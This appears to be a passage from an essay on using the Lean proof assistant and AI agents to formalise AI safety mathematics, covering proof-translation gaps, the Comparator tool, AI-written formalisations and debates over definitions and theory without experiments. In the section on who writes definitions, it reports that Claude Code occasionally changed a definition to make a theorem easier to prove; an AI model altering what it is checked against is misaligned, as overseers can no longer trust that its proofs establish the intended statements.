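Lean's Comparator tool helps with several of these problems. It checks that a submitted solution proves a statement fixed in advance and uses only permitted axioms. It can also run a second proof checker. It cannot determine whether the fixed statement was the right one to prove.

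### When the translation changes the argument

Bastounis and colleagues focus mainly on a different gap, between the Lean proof and the written proof that people read. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 this product equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted that proof, so the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

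They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. At one point the paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean code needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different methods.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Their objection therefore matters less to an engineer who wants a guarantee that her tank will never overheat than to a researcher who wants to know why an alignment method works, or to reuse one step of the argument elsewhere. The engineer needs only a true theorem about the right model, while the researcher also needs a correct explanation. In a declaration they initiated in September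 2026, 25 Fields medallists warned that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

Using other AI systems to check translations has had mixed results. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code, with AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users soon disputed this. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but a reader who went through the formalised statements could not find one without a fatal error.

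*FormaTheoria* (2026), a system for translating mathematical literature into Lean, prevents its agents from changing existing statements. It also has a separate AI agent review each new statement against a list of common errors, which includes moving part of a theorem's conclusion into its assumptions. In alignment theory, this error could turn "an agent trained this way is safe" into "a safe agent trained this way is safe", which is trivially true.

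Bastounis and colleagues show that no program, not even one that could solve the halting problem, can always tell whether a definition like "the smallest number for which this equation has no solution" picks out a number. Like Rice's theorem, this result applies to programs that must be right in every case. A cautious translator could require a proof that the number exists before continuing, but this would rule out some good definitions.

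That caution wouldn't catch a simpler error. Suppose a translator is given "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and writes "there are infinitely many prime numbers" in Lean. Both statements are meaningful and have proofs, so only someone who knows which one the author meant can spot the mistake.

### AI-assisted work on alignment

The startup Resolution has used AI to formalise the resolution of singularities, the technique from algebraic geometry that mathematicians use to calculate learning coefficients exactly. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 478*, a researcher worked with AI agents on two plans, one short enough for people to follow and one of 112 pages that divided the proof into small steps. An agent then carried out the longer plan by assigning work to other agents, which wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week at an estimated cost of $135,000, or about 23 cents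 a line.

Resolution says it has used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory, and hopes to use the theory to shape how models learn. This is a gain, because work that once took too long to be worth starting is now practical. But Heisuke Hironaka had proved the theorem in 1964, so the agents had an agreed statement and a large literature to follow. The formal proof also does not establish whether the theory's account of Bayesian learners applies to networks trained by gradient descent.

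AI systems can also suggest what to prove. One night in July 2026, while Levine slept, Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of open problems in the mathematics of AI safety. Levine then had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether each problem was open, precisely stated and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed became the first entries in a public repository, Math for AI Safety. Sol found the gap in Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem during this audit.

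Relevance to safety is the hardest of Sol's three tests to check. A counterexample can show that a problem is badly stated, and a literature search may show that someone has already solved it, but no similar procedure can show that solving a problem would make an AI system safer.

Mario Brčić maintains a companion project, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which collects Lean proofs of results relevant to safety and gives verdicts on submitted solutions to Levine's problems. In an earlier survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brčić and Yampolskiy (2021) explain that an impossibility theorem shows that a problem cannot be solved "as described in the claim". A different description may allow a solution. For example, proof-carrying code avoids the limit that Rice's theorem puts on safety checkers.

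### Who should write the definitions?

In a 2026 proposal on Manifund, a funding website, a trained mathematician proposed to write definitions and theorem statements in Lean without AI help and leave most of the proofs to AI. Candidates for formalization include quantilizers, logical induction, and the work of Wentworth, Kosoy and LawZero. The applicant asked for between $7,000 and $30,000.

The work is divided this way because Lean can check a proof from an untrusted source, but no equally robust tool exists for checking a definition. The applicant had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Under the proposal, Comparator would detect this by comparing the AI's solution with the human-written statement.

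Each file would also contain small theorems that test the definitions. For a quantilizer, one test might be that setting *q* to 1 gives back the trusted distribution, since the top 100% of actions includes every action. A definition that failed this test would be wrong, though one that passed could still be wrong in other ways. The applicant also suggests testing how well people can spot deliberately misleading formal statements, which would be useful to know before relying on people to catch them.

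The plan works best when a theorem's statement is much shorter than its proof. If a safety theorem needed thousands of lines to describe the world and define harm, writing and checking those lines by hand would become the main task.

The applicant concedes that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system. The field's recent history mostly supports this, although proofs have sometimes been the problem. The gap in Critch's argument went unnoticed for ten years, and Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 proof about natural latents turned out to be invalid. Writing those arguments in Lean would have exposed the faulty steps.

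Other problems are not stated exactly enough for anyone to attempt a proof. ARC's main conjecture uses the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition. The first step in Levine's problem about deep linear networks is to define a new version of the learning coefficient.

Levine also gives an example of the practical harm a missing definition can do. A company wants its recommendation system to benefit users, but it never defines "benefit" and measures success by the time people spend on the platform. The system may then favour content that makes people angry or addicted because it holds their attention, and even a flawless proof that the system maximises time on the platform would not prevent this.

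Levine proposes aiming for AI that is legible, steerable and cooperative. People could understand how such an AI represents concepts, change its behaviour predictably with simple interventions, and expect broadly good results when it deals with people and other AI systems. Levine thinks these properties could be defined and measured with great effort, but says many safety researchers feel that the properties leave out something essential.

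### Is theory without experiments worth doing?

*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes its field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. The field studies a real phenomenon, agents, with almost entirely mathematical methods, and its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. Altair sees no role for experiments in this work because powerful agents don't exist yet, building them to experiment on would be too dangerous, and current models don't display the phenomenon being studied. The post's main precedent is the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936 without experiments and before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

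A critical commenter on the post argues that researchers already have two kinds of partial agent to study, people and current AI models, and that a theory that doesn't apply to either is unlikely to be reliable for future systems. The commenter also complains that mathematics gives this work an "entirely unjustified appearance of rigor", and that people remember the few elegant theories that proved useful and forget the many that didn't. Computation may also be unusually easy to formalise, and even there theorems can mislead in practice, for example when a polynomial-time algorithm has constants too large for anyone to use it.

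Another commenter replied with a list of ideas that began with reasoning rather than experiments, including information theory, Turing machines and Einstein's work on simultaneity. The commenter added that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that the successful theories in physics lasted because scientists later tested and corrected them, and threw others away.

The critic's demand for tests is reasonable where a theory is supposed to describe real systems. A proof alone can't show whether people's concepts are natural latents, or whether networks trained by gradient descent tend to have small learning coefficients. But some useful results don't need an experiment. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a person's values from their mistakes, which is immediately useful to a designer who planned to learn values only from behaviour.

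RESI's founders take their precedent from cryptography, which shows how much a good definition can do. In the public-key system that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977, anyone can encrypt a message, and the same message always gives the same result. An eavesdropper who knows that a message is either "buy" or "sell" can encrypt both words and see which one matches. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser, now one of RESI's founders, and Silvio Micali proposed a stricter definition of security, under which an encrypted message must give an efficient eavesdropper essentially no help in learning anything about its contents. A public-key system must use randomness to meet this definition, so that the same message looks different each time it is encrypted.

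In this case the invention came before the definition, which then revealed the invention's weakness. RESI likewise expects definitions and constructions to develop together, and says that an impossibility result may show that a problem needs restating. It also plans to test promising designs in real systems, which answers part of the objection to Altair's approach. But it is much harder to agree on what an AI system shouldn't do than on what an eavesdropper shouldn't learn, which cryptographers could settle fairly easily.

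Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, defends the mathematical approach more generally in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), arguing that mathematics is critical to understanding the foundations of a technology in a "precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". Kosoy wants a theory of agents for a more specific reason, which is to prove that alignment protocols work. Such a theory may become more useful as AI takes over more of the research, because automated researchers will need well-chosen problems to work on.

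The remaining objection is that all this may take too long. RESI replies that foundational fields can move quickly once the right people concentrate on the right questions, and that partial results can improve current systems in the meantime. *My research agenda in agent foundations* concedes that one more person would usually do more good by helping to slow AI development than by joining the field, though its author continues to work on theory because of a personal advantage in that work.
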